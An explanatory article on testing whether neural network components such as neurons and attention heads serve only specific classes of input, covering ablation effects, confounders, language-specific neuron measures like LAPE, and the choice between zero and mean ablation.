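# Testing whether neural network components serve only specific classes of input

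## What it means for a component to serve one class of input

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit its training examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the layout of the network, but not what each part ends up computing. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to find that out afterward by examining and altering the parts. They often report that a part serves one class of input, such as a neuron for French, a group of neurons for computer code, or a neuron for pictures of beds. A *component* is any part of a network, such as a neuron or a group of neurons, that a researcher can remove separately from the rest. A *category* is the class of input that a component is said to serve.

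People use these job descriptions to explain why a model produced a given output and to decide how to edit models. Someone who wants to correct a false fact or delete dangerous knowledge has to choose which components to change, and if those components serve only one category, the edit should not affect the model's handling of other inputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that finding the mechanism behind a behavior does not guarantee control over it. Predicting an edit's side effects requires evidence about the inputs that the component supposedly does not serve, and many studies collect little of it.

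### The parts of a language model

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of *layers* then updates these vectors, and each layer adds its output to the sum of what came before. That running sum, one vector per position in the text, is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

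Each layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several *attention heads* that work in parallel. At each position in the text, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, forms a weighted sum of the information there, and adds the result to the residual stream. Heads therefore move information between positions, for example from an opening bracket to the place where the closing bracket is due. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original size. A *neuron* is one of the numbers this function outputs, and its value on a particular input is its activation. Image classifiers also have layers and neurons, but their output is a probability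 for each label, such as "bed" or "church".

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated kinds of input, and changing such a neuron affects the model's behavior on each kind. This makes individual neurons awkward to study, so researchers also work with learned *features*, which are usually directions in activation space that involve many neurons.

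### The effect of removing a component

To *ablate* a component is to disable it while the network runs, by setting its output to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. The rest of the network carries on as usual. The researcher then compares the probability of the correct answer in the two runs. In a language model, the correct answer is normally the token that really does come next in the text. For a single input x, the ablation effect is

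d(x) = log p(correct answer, intact network) − log p(correct answer, ablated network).

Suppose the intact model gives the correct closing bracket in a line of Python a probability of 0.80, and removing one head lowers it to 0.60. Then d = ln 0.80 − ln 0.60 = 0.29 nats, where a nat is the unit of log probability for natural logarithms. A positive d means the component helped on that input, while a negative d means the model did better without it.

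A claim about a category needs an average, so D(A) is the mean of d over inputs from category A. The *interaction*, D(A) − D(B), is how much more removing the same component hurts the model on category A than on category B. Barez and colleagues define matching quantities under other symbols, with s(S, x) as the effect of components S on one input and its mean taken over the prompts that represent a behavior. But their specificity score is a ratio, which divides the size of the effect on the target behavior by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviors. This ratio doesn't show how large the effects are. If code is the target, effects of 0.3 nats on code and 0.1 on prose give a score of 0.75, and so do effects of 0.003 and 0.001. The score also falls whenever someone adds a control on which the component has any effect. The difference in nats has neither problem,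 but readers have to know what counts as a large difference.

### Three meanings of "this head handles code"

Take an invented attention head that a researcher describes as handling code. The description could mean any of the following.

*Selective activity* means that the head responds more strongly to code than to prose. Recording the head's output is enough to check for selective activity, but finding it does not establish what removing the head would do.

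A *category-specific effect* means that removing the head hurts code more than prose, so D(code) − D(prose) is above zero. Prose may suffer too.

An *exclusive effect* means that removing the head hurts the model's performance on code and hardly affects its performance on anything else. D(code) is clearly positive, and D for every other category tested lies within the *equivalence margin*, the largest effect the researcher declared in advance to be negligible.

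The table below shows the possibilities, using made-up numbers and a margin of 0.01 nats on either side of zero. It includes a head that is useful on every class of input, because a researcher who tests only on code cannot tell it from the others.

| Pattern | Head's output | D(code) | D(prose) | D(code) − D(prose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective activity alone | Stronger on code | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
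| Useful everywhere | Any | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Category-specific effect | Any | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Exclusive effect | Any | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

An exclusive effect is always category-specific as well, but a component's activity can be category-specific when its effect is not, and vice versa. For example, a head can produce equally strong output on code and prose but matter only for code. If a component's output is exactly zero throughout a piece of prose, we know without running the test that setting it to zero changes nothing there. This rarely helps with attention heads, because they almost never output exactly zero.

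Researchers have found real components close to the first row. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a language model whose firing tracks the distinction between function words and content words. Ablating it changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to redundancy. It argues that training spreads the same information over many units, so removing any one has little effect, and that a fair test would remove the shared direction from all of them together. That may well be right, but it would show that the distinction matters to the model, not that the single unit does. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) had already warned that striking pictures of what excites a neuron lead people to assume, without checking, that the neuron is responsible for a well-defined part of the network's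 behavior.

Components in the "useful everywhere" row are harder to spot, because they look specialized when an ablation is tested only on the target category. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five language models. For each task, they scored all the attention heads and MLP blocks and kept those that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. On most tasks, removing the chosen set reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and makeup. But removing the set chosen for a different task reduced accuracy almost as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under another. For sets of individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

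That comparison holds the task fixed and varies what is removed. Li and Subramani also ran a test closer to the interaction, removing components that belonged to one task's set but not another's and measuring the damage on all the tasks. Removing these components mostly hurt other tasks as much as the task they belonged to. The exception was addition, where the ablated models lost 95% of their accuracy, compared with 25% on the other tasks. The effect was much larger on addition but not exclusive to it. Li and Subramani suggest that editing methods that alter whole weight matrices may disturb behaviors that nobody meant to change.

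A cleaner category-specific effect appears in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), which studied neurons in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that fire for one sense of an ambiguous word such as "match" or "light". Ablating them raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. This evidence probably does not show that the effect is exclusive to one sense. Ablating an equal number of neurons that do not distinguish the senses changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17, so a shift of 0.10 is about what any such removal produces, but whether it is negligible depends on the margin used.

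A component can also affect only one class of input without being needed for it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names, using sentences where the model must pick which of two people received something. Ablating one feature cut the logit difference between the right and wrong names (the log of the ratio of their probabilities) by an average of 0.67 when the feature's preferred name was the answer, with essentially no effect on other prompts. But with fifteen such features ablated at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. The features' effects were therefore largely specific to their preferred names, but the model rarely needed these features to choose correctly.

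### The parallel in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced a similar question: whether a drug that works on average works better in some patients than in others. Ablation corresponds to the treatment, an input to a patient, the category to the patient subgroup, and the interaction to the subgroup effect. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* also gives "interaction" as the general term for what epidemiologists call effect modification.

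*Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) describes a hypothetical trial of a blood-pressure drug with 760 participants. Overall, patients on the drug die at 0.73 times the rate of those without it, and the ratio is 0.71 among patients under 50 and 0.73 among the rest. The drug helps, and there is no sign that its effect depends on age. The equivalent ablation result is a D well away from zero in both categories and an interaction close to zero, as with the head that is useful everywhere.

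The parallel with an ordinary trial fails in one respect, which helps people studying networks. A patient in a trial either gets the drug or does not, so the trial shows only one of that patient's two possible outcomes. As *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests* explains, this makes the effect of a treatment on any single person impossible to observe, and only average effects can be estimated. A network can process the same input twice, once with the component and once without, so each input acts as its own control. The quantity d(x) is the individual effect that cannot be observed in a trial.

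Medicine's nearest equivalent to ablation is the crossover trial, which gives each participant both treatments in turn. According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a crossover trial can in theory match an ordinary trial's precision with half the participants or fewer. Its weakness is carryover, where the first treatment is still acting when the second begins. Ablation has no carryover, since the next run starts from the same weights. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) argues that causal analysis of networks is almost the reverse of causal analysis elsewhere, because researchers know every parameter and can intervene as often as they like, but the parameters have no obvious meaning.

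Running each input both ways removes a lot of noise. The log probability of the correct token may be −0.01 in one line of code and −6 in the next, and subtracting within each line cancels most of that spread. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same question-by-question subtraction for comparing two language models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the gain on a test of 164 programming problems. Two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance if the comparison uses only their overall accuracies, and by about 8 if it pairs their results on each problem.

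However, the pairing applies only within each category. No passage is both code and prose, so D(code) and D(prose) come from different inputs, and the uncertainty in both carries over to the interaction.

### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that a fixed input and a fixed ablation fully determine the network's output. The results still depend on chance because the inputs are sampled, and another sample of code would have given a somewhat different D(code). Three statistical terms describe how much the choice of sample affects the results.

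The *standard error* is the typical distance between a sample's mean and the mean over an unlimited supply of such inputs. For independent inputs, it equals the standard deviation (the spread of the individual values) divided by the square root of the number of inputs. In an example from *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025), 36 people have an average blood sugar of 106 with a standard deviation of 30, so the standard error is 30/√36 = 5.

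A 95% *confidence interval* runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to about two above it, which here is 96 to 116. The 95% describes the method rather than any single interval. Over many valid studies, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value.

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from a hypothesis as the one observed, if that hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. The hypothesis is usually that the true effect is zero. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

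People often misinterpret p-values and confidence intervals, even when they are trained researchers. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, from students to methodology instructors.

Suppose the researcher tests the category-specific version of the invented head on 400 code inputs and 400 prose inputs, and d has a standard deviation of 0.6 nats in each category. Both standard errors are then 0.6/20 = 0.03. The interaction of 0.20 has a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.042, which gives an interval from about 0.12 to 0.28 and a p-value of around two in a million. The head therefore matters more for code. But the interval for D(prose) runs from 0.04 to 0.16, wholly outside the margin of 0.01, so the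 exclusive claim is false. If D(prose) were 0.02 instead, its p-value would be about 0.5, but that would not show that the head is unnecessary for prose, because the interval would still reach 0.08, eight times the margin.

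## Choosing the categories and the inputs that stand for them

In the worked example, removing the invented head raised the loss by 0.20 nats more on code than on prose. With 400 inputs on each side, chance is a poor explanation for that difference. But code also has more brackets, shorter lines and more repetition than prose, and it is usually easier to predict. A head that helps with brackets everywhere, including in legal citations and chemical formulas, could produce the same difference. Brackets are a *confounder*, an attribute that varies with the category and could explain the effect on its own. Collecting more data doesn't fix the problem, because the added code will also have more brackets than the added prose.

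### How researchers find candidates

Testing every neuron on every category by ablation would be slow, so researchers usually make a shortlist based on activity. The most common method is to run a large set of inputs through the network, take the ten or twenty that activate a neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this method with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat. Every picture that activates it shows a pet, which is also an animal, so "pet" and "animal" both look like perfect labels. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo rule out "animal" because they are animals that don't activate the neuron, but for that same reason they never appear among the strongest examples.

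A *selectivity index* does use the other inputs. The simplest version is the neuron's average activation on the category minus its average on everything else. It has the opposite weakness when the category is rare. Suppose a set of 10,000 pictures includes 50 dogs and 50 cats, and a neuron outputs 1 on dogs and cats and 0 on the rest. The index for "pet" is 1. For "dog" it is 1 − 50/9,950, or about 0.995, even though that label misses half the pictures that activate the neuron.

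Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures by deleting half of a concept's correct labels, or adding as many wrong ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed reliably. One was intersection over union, the number of inputs that both show the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. For the six pictures, it is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Ordinary correlation also passed, but it failed under a common shortcut in which half the inputs are strongly activating examples and the rest are random. With that sampling, adding wrong labels lowered the score for only 60% of neurons, compared with nearly all of them under uniform sampling.

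### LAPE, a measure for language neurons

For neurons that seem to serve one human language, a widely used measure is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced it and calculated it from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. For each neuron, the calculation starts with the share of tokens in each language on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing these shares by their total gives proportions q that add up to one, and the score is their entropy:

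LAPE = −Σ q ln q, summed over the languages.

Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of French tokens, 6% of English tokens and 6% of Chinese tokens. These rates add up to 0.72, so the proportions are 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, and the entropy is 0.57. The entropy would be ln 3, or 1.10, if the neuron fired equally often in all three languages, and 0 if it fired in only one. Neurons with low entropy are therefore the candidates for being language-specific, and Tang and colleagues kept the 1% with the lowest entropy.

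The division removes information about how often the neuron fires overall. A neuron that fires on 0.6%, 0.06% and 0.06% of tokens also scores 0.57, though it is almost always silent. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues required a neuron's firing rate in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all the firing rates, which was 51.5% of tokens in the largest model they studied.

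The score also depends on which languages the researcher includes. Suppose the "French" neuron above fires on 60% of Spanish tokens as well. Adding Spanish to the comparison raises its score from 0.57 to 1.00, and it now appears to serve both French and Spanish, although the neuron itself hasn't changed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only relative to a set of several languages. Their seven languages did not include Portuguese or Italian, so some of their "Spanish" neurons may serve those languages equally well.

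*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that neurons shared by several languages still count as specific to each of them if the entropy is low enough. About a quarter of the neurons that Tang and colleagues found for Chinese and Japanese were the same neurons. They suggest that this is because the two languages share some characters, in which case these neurons may have more to do with the characters than with either language.

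### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

BERT is a language model from 2018 that can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, treated each number as a neuron and found the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences among questions from Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia passages described dated events, such as a football club's talks in June 2006 about a new stadium. The top sentences from novels described characters pulling objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie, out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who looked only at the Quora questions would have concluded that the neuron responds to songs.

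Neuron 221 was typical. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two people each set of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. For random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers, both people found patterns in 82% of the sets. So a clear theme among a neuron's top examples is weak evidence that the neuron encodes that theme, since a random mixture produces one just as often.

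"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion to three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow slice of English, and the slices sit in different regions of BERT's vector space. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to lie near each other and share a topic, whatever the direction encodes. Third, annotators make errors, and one reported patterns at nearly three times the rate of another.

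Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In any one dataset, this held for 23% to 30% of the pairs of word and neuron, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, where chance would produce almost none. A few relationships therefore hold generally, but more than nine in ten of those found in any one dataset fail in at least one of the others.

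### Heads that did more than their task suggested

Attention heads in a more recent model show the same problem. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. One of the heads involved counts the characters since the last line break. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing what a head does on ordinary text, and reports two other behaviors in the same head. The model receives the year 1776 as two tokens, "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also joins the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

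These behaviors have no obvious connection to line width, and they formed separate clusters in the head's activations. Together, the three covered most of what Luger and colleagues saw the head do. But the rule for years was incomplete. When they tried one year after another in the same prompt, the head attended strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years, which they had not noticed in ordinary examples.

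Earlier research on how the model answers multiple-choice questions had identified another head, which seemed to select the right answer. On ordinary text, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues concluded that the head does a more general job, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. Choosing an answer is one case of this. Their best guess is that the head does only this, but they aren't fully convinced because they have no description of the job precise enough to check against every example.

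Both findings concern where the heads attend. No one removed the heads to see what the model lost, but the findings still show which inputs an ablation study would need. A study of the line-width head that compared only wrapped and unwrapped text could easily report an exclusive effect because it would not test dates.

### Whether "Hindi neurons" serve Hindi or its script

Most languages in these studies have a characteristic script, so on ordinary text a neuron that serves Hindi is hard to tell from one that serves Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They used two Llama models from Meta, with roughly 1 and 8 billion weights, and two Gemma models from Google, with roughly 2 and 9 billion. In each model they examined MLP neurons and features from sparse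 autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once.

Verma and colleagues took their text from FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages, so topic and meaning stay constant across languages. For each language with a non-Latin script, software converted the sentences into Latin letters, once with diacritics (marks such as the bar in "ā") and once without. They ran LAPE separately on the original text and on each romanized version, then measured the overlap between the selected sets as intersection over union (Jaccard similarity).

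For Hindi, the three versions of the text selected almost entirely different neurons and features. Across the non-Latin languages, the overlap between native and romanized text was typically below 0.3, averaging about 0.11 in the smaller Llama model and 0.25 in the larger one. The overlap between the neurons selected by romanized text and the English neurons was close to zero.

Shuffling the words within each sentence, which keeps every word intact but destroys the grammar, had much less effect. The overlap with the original selection was about 0.60, and it was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. Shuffling also serves as a control for LAPE's sharp 1% cutoff, which will exclude some neurons after any small change to the text. The shuffling results show that the cutoff alone doesn't produce overlaps as low as 0.11.

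The "Hindi" neurons, then, are largely neurons for Hindi in its usual script. But script may not explain the whole difference, because the models also understand romanized text less well. Verma and colleagues had them translate into English and scored the results for similarity to a reference translation. The smaller Llama model scored 0.58 from native Hindi and 0.14 from romanized Hindi, while the larger model scored 0.72 and 0.42. Some of the neurons may have stopped activating because the model no longer recognized the words. Russian is better evidence for the effect of script, because the larger model scored 0.75 from native text and 0.67 from romanized text, yet the overlap in neurons was still low.

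Spelling matters as well as script. The two romanized versions of a language both use Latin letters, yet the sets of neurons that responded to them overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the set for the native text. Removing diacritics changes how the model divides words into tokens, which may be enough to change which neurons respond.

A further problem is that LAPE compares each neuron's responses across languages, and Verma and colleagues romanized all the non-Latin languages together. A neuron could respond to Hindi exactly as before and still no longer be selected as a Hindi neuron because it now responded to romanized Russian too. The English results suggest that this kind of change happened. English text is the same in the native and romanized runs, but LAPE selected some English neurons only in the native run. It would be cleaner to keep the other languages in their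 native scripts and add romanized Hindi as one more entry in the comparison.

Serbian provides some evidence on the other side. It has two scripts in everyday use, Latin and Cyrillic, and letters convert almost perfectly between them. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the features that 30 sentences activated in five Gemma models. The features overlapped by 0.58 on average for the same sentence in the two scripts, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Rewording a sentence within one script changed the active features slightly more than switching script did.

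These results are compatible with those of Verma and colleagues. Karne counted every active feature, most of which presumably carry meaning, while LAPE keeps only the few that best distinguish one language from another. Those few could easily depend on script even if the rest do not. Training data also contains far more natural Serbian in both scripts than Hindi in the spellings that conversion software produces. However, Karne's sample is small, and he ran no ablations.

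### What the causal tests add

Verma and colleagues did intervene on neurons. They divided each language's neurons into those that LAPE selected only in native text and those it also selected in romanized text. They then replaced the neurons' activations with averages from another language, using English averages for Hindi and Hindi averages for English. The table gives the resulting perplexity divided by the intact model's, averaged over 100 sentences. A value above 1 means worse prediction.

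| Model | English, native only | English, both versions | Hindi, native only | Hindi, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.50 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.95 | 7.74 | 1.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.21 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 2.23 |

In the Llama models, the native-only neurons clearly matter more than the neurons that survive romanization. But for both languages, ablating them lowers perplexity in the smaller model and raises it in the larger one. For Hindi, the average loss per token (the log of perplexity) changes by about −1.2 nats in the smaller model and +2.0 in the larger. Verma and colleagues attribute the apparent improvement in the smaller model to a switch into fluent English, and the damage in the larger one partly to switches into languages such as Bengali. Their explanation for the smaller model makes sense only if they measured perplexity on the model's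 own output, because a drift toward English should have made predictions worse on a fixed Hindi text. In Gemma, ablating the Hindi neurons that survive romanization did more damage than ablating the native-only ones, contrary to the general pattern.

They also set to zero the neurons that LAPE selected both before and after shuffling. In Hindi this multiplied perplexity by 2.8 in the smaller Llama model and 4.3 in the larger, while zeroing random sets of neurons had almost no effect. The smaller model began to mix Devanagari and Latin letters inside single words, which fits with these neurons handling script. In Gemma the controls are harder to interpret, because zeroing random neurons multiplied perplexity by between 0.15 and 3.15. A *matched control* is a random set with the same size and layers as the set under test. These random sets matched only in size, even though LAPE neurons tend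 to concentrate in certain layers.

A larger gap is that the tests don't measure an interaction between which neurons are altered and which language the model is processing. Verma and colleagues altered the Hindi neurons while the model processed Hindi, and the English neurons while it processed English. They didn't test the Hindi neurons on English, on romanized Hindi or on another language written in Devanagari. The selection results give good reason to suspect that script matters, but the ablations don't establish that these neurons specifically serve Hindi or its script.

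### Building a better comparison

Experimenters can avoid these problems by listing, before they run any tests, the other attributes that could produce the predicted result. The table lists them for the claim that a head serves code.

| Attribute | How it could mislead | Inputs that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Script and symbols | The head handles brackets | Prose with many brackets, such as legal citations |
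| Length | The head handles short lines | Prose with line breaks at the same width |
| Word frequency | The head handles rare tokens, such as variable names | Prose with equally rare names |
| Topic | The head handles talk of software | English documentation for the same programs |
| Difficulty | The head matters more where text is easy to predict | Prose that the intact model predicts equally well |

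Inputs that separate two attributes, such as language and script, are better than inputs that only balance them. For Hindi, the useful set is Hindi in Devanagari, Hindi in Latin letters, Marathi (another language that uses Devanagari) and English. If a neuron serves Hindi, removing it should lower performance on both versions of Hindi but not on Marathi. If it serves Devanagari, removing it should lower performance on Marathi and on Hindi in Devanagari, but not on Hindi in Latin letters. If performance drops only on Hindi in Devanagari, the neuron probably serves particular Hindi words in their usual spelling.

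Some languages are unsuitable for this kind of test. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a classifier to identify about 200 languages from a Llama model's internal vectors. It scored 0.99 or 1.00 (where 1 is perfect) on Thai in every layer, but at most 0.77 on Hindi, which it confused with other languages written in Devanagari. No other language in the data uses the Thai script, so the high score may reflect little more than the script. A neuron that seems specific to Thai may also be responding only to the script, and a test can't rule this out unless it includes romanized Thai.

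Occasionally, inputs from two categories can have identical text. Martins and Dunn collected 70 sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They put a clearly Spanish or clearly Portuguese sentence before each one and examined only the vectors for the ambiguous sentence. Any difference between the vectors must then come from the context, but it may not come from the context's language. In the example they print, the Portuguese opening means "I informed him about this yesterday" and the Spanish one means "There's no way out", so the meaning changed too. Using translations of one opening sentence would have kept the meaning the same.

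Where a confound can't be separated from the category, the researcher can match inputs on it, for example by comparing words from the same frequency band. Matching on difficulty matters especially for ablation, because when a model predicts a text poorly, removing any one component will have little effect. But matched inputs may be unusual. Prose as predictable as code is likely to be boilerplate, and a result on boilerplate may not hold for novels. It also makes no sense to match on every property, because symbols and short lines are part of what makes text code. If the effect also appears on brackets in legal citations, the researcher should change the claim to one about brackets.

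Tests that use purpose-built inputs should also include ordinary text. Luger and colleagues suspected that one attention head singles out items that don't belong with the rest. They generated 185 sentences that each placed five cities in one country, though one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of these, the head attended most strongly from the country's name to the foreign city. When they returned to ordinary text, the pattern was much messier, and some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places. The other categories in a test should therefore include a broad sample of the text the model normally handles, plus the categories most similar to the target. If the target is code, those would include mathematics, tables, recipes and web addresses.

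Finally, the researcher should write down the categories and the predicted direction before measuring any ablation effects. Seven languages can form 126 different groups that leave at least one language out, so someone who chooses the category afterward can nearly always find a group that fits the results. The predicted direction matters just as much. Verma and colleagues cite both the 0.31 and the 7.74 as evidence that the Hindi neurons are extremely sensitive, but a prediction that removing these neurons raises the loss on Hindi would have failed in one model and succeeded in the other.

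Researchers can look at activity first to find candidates, provided they test on *held-out data*, meaning inputs that played no part in choosing the component. For the invented head, a plan could define code as Python, Java and C functions of 50 to 200 tokens with the comments removed, and prose as news, fiction and documentation of the same length. The near neighbors would be legal citations and mathematics. The plan would include two predictions, that D(code) − D(prose) is above zero and that the difference remains when legal citations replace the prose. Under this plan, the claim about code fails if the second prediction fails.

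## Removing the component and measuring the loss

Under the plan for the invented head, removing it should hurt code more than prose. Before testing this, the researcher has to decide where in the network to intervene, what to replace the head's output with, and how to measure the damage. A poor choice on any of these can produce a false difference between code and prose or hide a real one.

### Where to intervene in an attention layer

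Each attention head computes its own short vector. The layer joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, the *output projection*, to get the vector that it adds to the residual stream. Every number in that final vector can include contributions from all the heads.

Suppose a layer has two heads, which output the single numbers 2 and 3, and the output projection computes their sum and their difference. The layer's output is then (5, −1). Removing the first head means setting the 2 to zero before the projection, which gives (3, −3). Setting the first number of the layer's output to zero instead gives (0, −1). This deletes the sum and keeps the difference, although each depends on both heads.

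It is easy to delete a slice of the layer's output by mistake, because it has the same size as one head's vector. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code for GPT-2, where it produced an entirely different list of important heads. The corrected code zeroes the head's slice of the vector that enters the projection. Automatic tests confirm that the intervention changes only that slice, and that the layer produces exactly its original output after the intervention ends.

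Two more checks are easy to run. Replacing a head's output with itself should give d = 0 on every input. Because the projection is linear, the heads' contributions should add up to the layer's output, apart from any constant that the projection adds. In the example, the heads contribute (2, 2) and (3, −3), which sum to (5, −1). For a neuron, the intervention belongs after the nonlinear function and before the second matrix.

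### Zero ablation

Setting the output to zero shows how well the network performs when the component contributes nothing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the use of this method on attention heads to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who found that most of BERT's 144 heads made little difference to accuracy.

Removing a component changes the residual stream that later layers receive, so the measured effect includes their reactions. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) blocks some of these reactions by recording every head's attention weights in the intact network and reusing them in the ablated run. The removal can then change the information later heads carry, but not the positions they attend to. In that study, results were similar with and without the reused weights.

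The main weakness of zero ablation is that zero may be a very unusual value for the component. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split a head's output into its average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zeroing removes both. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats the researcher Neel Nanda's example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. The 100 carries no information about the input, but the later layers were trained with it present, so removing it could badly damage the model.

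Removing even a component that is irrelevant to the task can cause this sort of damage, because later components can then receive inputs unlike any in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut a model down to the parts one task needs, and had to keep more parts when it zeroed the rest than when it replaced the rest with averages.

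Many models put the same marker at the start of every input, and heads often attend to it when nothing else is relevant. This position needs separate treatment. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, don't ablate the outputs there, because they are identical for every input and so can't carry information about any particular one.

### Mean ablation and the reference set

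Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a *reference set* of inputs. This tests whether the network depends on the output varying from one input to the next. Mean-ablating the head that always adds 100 would have no effect, because its average output is also 100.

The result for a category depends heavily on which inputs are averaged to produce the replacement for the head's output. Suppose the output is a single number that averages 3 on code and 1 on prose, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that changing it raises the loss by 0.1 nats times the square of the change on any text. The average increase in loss in a category is then 0.1 × (1 + g²), where g is the gap between the replacement and the category's own average.

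| Replacement value | D(code) | D(prose) | D(code) − D(prose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mean over prose (1.0) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mean over 90% prose, 10% code (1.2) | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Mean over equal amounts of both (2.0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Mean over code (3.0) | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Each category's own mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The head and the network are the same in every row. Replacing the head's output with its mean over prose makes the head seem to serve code, because that mean is an ordinary value for prose but an unusual one for code. Using the mean over code makes the head seem to serve prose. A reference set of general web text would probably give a result like the third row's, since most of it is prose.

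Replacing the head's output with its mean for each category tests whether the head's variation within code matters more than its variation within prose. It preserves any constant signal that the text is code. Using a single replacement for both categories disturbs that signal too, but the damage depends on how far the replacement is from each category's usual value. The researcher should therefore run both versions, with equal amounts of code and prose in the shared reference set. If a difference appears only with the prose mean, the evidence supports the narrower claim that the model does worse on code when the head's output is fixed at its prose average.

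This qualification applies to Verma and colleagues, who replaced the activations of Hindi neurons with averages from English. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of low-resource languages, also used averages from another language, the one it transferred from. It repeated the tests with zeros instead of averages and found that the heads it had selected still mattered most on average, although some other results became more variable.

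Differences in sample length can also distort the average. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each position in the text, using 20,000 samples. If only one prompt in the set reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own value, so the ablation removes nothing. They avoided this by pooling the later positions. Code and prose samples should have similar lengths for the same reason.

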